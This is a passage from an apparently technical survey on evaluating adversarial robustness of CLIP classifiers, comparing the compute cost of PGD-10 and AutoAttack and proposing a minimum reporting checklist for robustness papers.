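None of these is a maintained leaderboard that ranks robust CLIP models on a zero-shot suite under a strong attack, and it is unclear whether one exists elsewhere. Papers from 2026 still retrain their baselines or copy their scores, which suggests no leaderboard has become the common reference.

### What a strong test costs

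CLIP papers use weak attacks mainly to save computing time. A gradient step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, while a query needs only a forward pass. For an image that stays correctly classified throughout, PGD-10 takes 10 gradient steps, and standard AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, PGD-10 takes the time of 20 passes and AutoAttack the time of 8,800.

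On a suite of 16,000 images (16 datasets of 1,000 each), PGD-10 would need 160,000 gradient steps if every image survived, while AutoAttack would need 30.4 million gradient steps and 80 million queries. The actual totals are lower because images that the model already gets wrong need no attack, and other images are dropped once an attack breaks them. The last column below assumes that the model has 61% clean and 32% robust accuracy, and that the first attack breaks every image that any attack can break.

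| Test | Passes per surviving image | Passes for the suite, all images surviving | Passes for the suite, 32% surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 20 | 0.32 million | 0.2 million |
| Two APGD attacks | 2,000 | 32 million | 11 million |
| Standard AutoAttack | 8,800 | 141 million | 46 million |

RobustBench reports that AutoAttack took 1.6 hours to test a ResNet-18, a small network, on 5,000 ImageNet images using one Tesla V100 graphics card. At that rate, 16,000 images would take about five hours. The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP needs roughly 40 times as much computation per image, so as a rough estimate the same test would take more than a week on that card. Newer cards are faster, but a paper that compares seven models at three radii needs 21 such runs.

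The middle row shows the compromise in *Robust CLIP*. Schlarmann and colleagues ran only the first two attacks of AutoAttack, on 1,000 images per dataset, and measured clean accuracy on all images. The row's pass count is based on nine target classes for the second attack, as in AutoAttack. With a single target, it would be only 400 passes per surviving image.

The compromise leaves out FAB and Square. Omitting FAB probably matters little. Croce and Hein attacked 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and FAB reached a lower accuracy than the targeted APGD attack on only four, by at most 2.4 points. Omitting Square saves the most time, since Square accounts for 5,000 of the 8,800 passes, but doing so removes the check for masked gradients. A tester could run Square on 100 surviving images per dataset for about 8 million passes. That sample would be too small to measure a small drop in accuracy, but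 large enough to expose a large failure.

The order of the attacks matters too. In the tests on image captions and questions, running half-precision attacks before single-precision ones took 40 minutes on average, compared with more than five hours for an earlier single-precision attack, and lowered scores further. With FARE4 as the image encoder, the caption score at 2/255 fell to 30.4, versus 67.9 under the earlier attack.

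### When a cheap test is enough

Tests that need little compute let researchers cover more datasets, radii and training settings, and a low score on one is enough to show that a model is not robust. In the example above, one AutoAttack run takes as much compute as about 235 runs of PGD-10.

Tests that need little compute also often rank models correctly. Among the 276 pairs formed by the 24 CIFAR-10 networks, replacing the untargeted APGD attack with the stronger targeted one kept the order in 246 pairs (89%), reversed it in 29 and broke one tie.

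But four networks, each of which lost between 8.5 and 12.5 points under the stronger attack, account for 22 of the 29 reversals. A weak attack therefore ranks ordinary models fairly well but is unreliable for the few that resist it for the wrong reason. New defences are the most likely to be in that group, because they add a loss or a component that the attack was not designed for. For example, PMG-AFT led TeCoA under PGD-100 but trailed it under CW and AutoAttack.

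PGD-10 is suitable for discarding methods and choosing settings, as long as it attacks the complete system. Showing that a new defence beats an old one requires stronger attacks.

### A minimum report

The evidence in the earlier sections suggests that a paper on a robust CLIP classifier should publish eight things, four of which are already on the 2019 checklist.

| What to publish | Why | On the 2019 checklist? |
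|---|---|---|
| Attack version, losses, steps, step size, restarts and number format | Two PGD-10 tests of undefended CLIP gave 17.38% and 2.70%, and the paper with the higher score gives no step size | Yes |
| Logit scale in the attack loss | Rounding can erase part of the gradient at a scale of 100, and leaving out the scale spreads the push over irrelevant classes | No |
| Class wording in training, attack and prediction | Attacking through random letters raised the measured accuracy of ordinary templates by about three points | No |
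| Datasets, test splits, image size during the attack, and sample size | Undefended CLIP's clean accuracy on Caltech101 is 32% in one paper and 85% in another | No |
| Clean and robust accuracy on each dataset | PCAM supplies nearly all of FARE4's average lead over TeCoA4 at 4/255 | No |
| Accuracy at several radii, with the same model and settings | FARE and TeCoA tie near their training radius, but TeCoA leads by more than six points at 4/255 | Yes |
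| An adaptive attack on the complete system, if the defence acts at test time | TTC's average accuracy fell from 16.46% to 1.11% | Yes |
| Weights of the new model and of any retrained baselines | PMG-AFT beats TeCoA by 7.58 points under AutoAttack with one pair of copies and trails by 10.86 with another | Yes, for the new model |

Only the additional radii and the adaptive attack need extra computation, since the tester already has the information for the other items. A tester who doesn't have enough compute to run them on the whole suite can use fewer images and report the sample size.

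Publishing which images each model classified correctly after the attack would also help. At one bit per image, the record for 16,000 images takes 2 kilobytes for each model and radius. Other researchers could then combine their attack results with the original ones image by image, as Carlini and colleagues recommend.

Releasing a model's weights saves the most work for anyone checking a claim. When Athalye and colleagues examined the ICLR defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.
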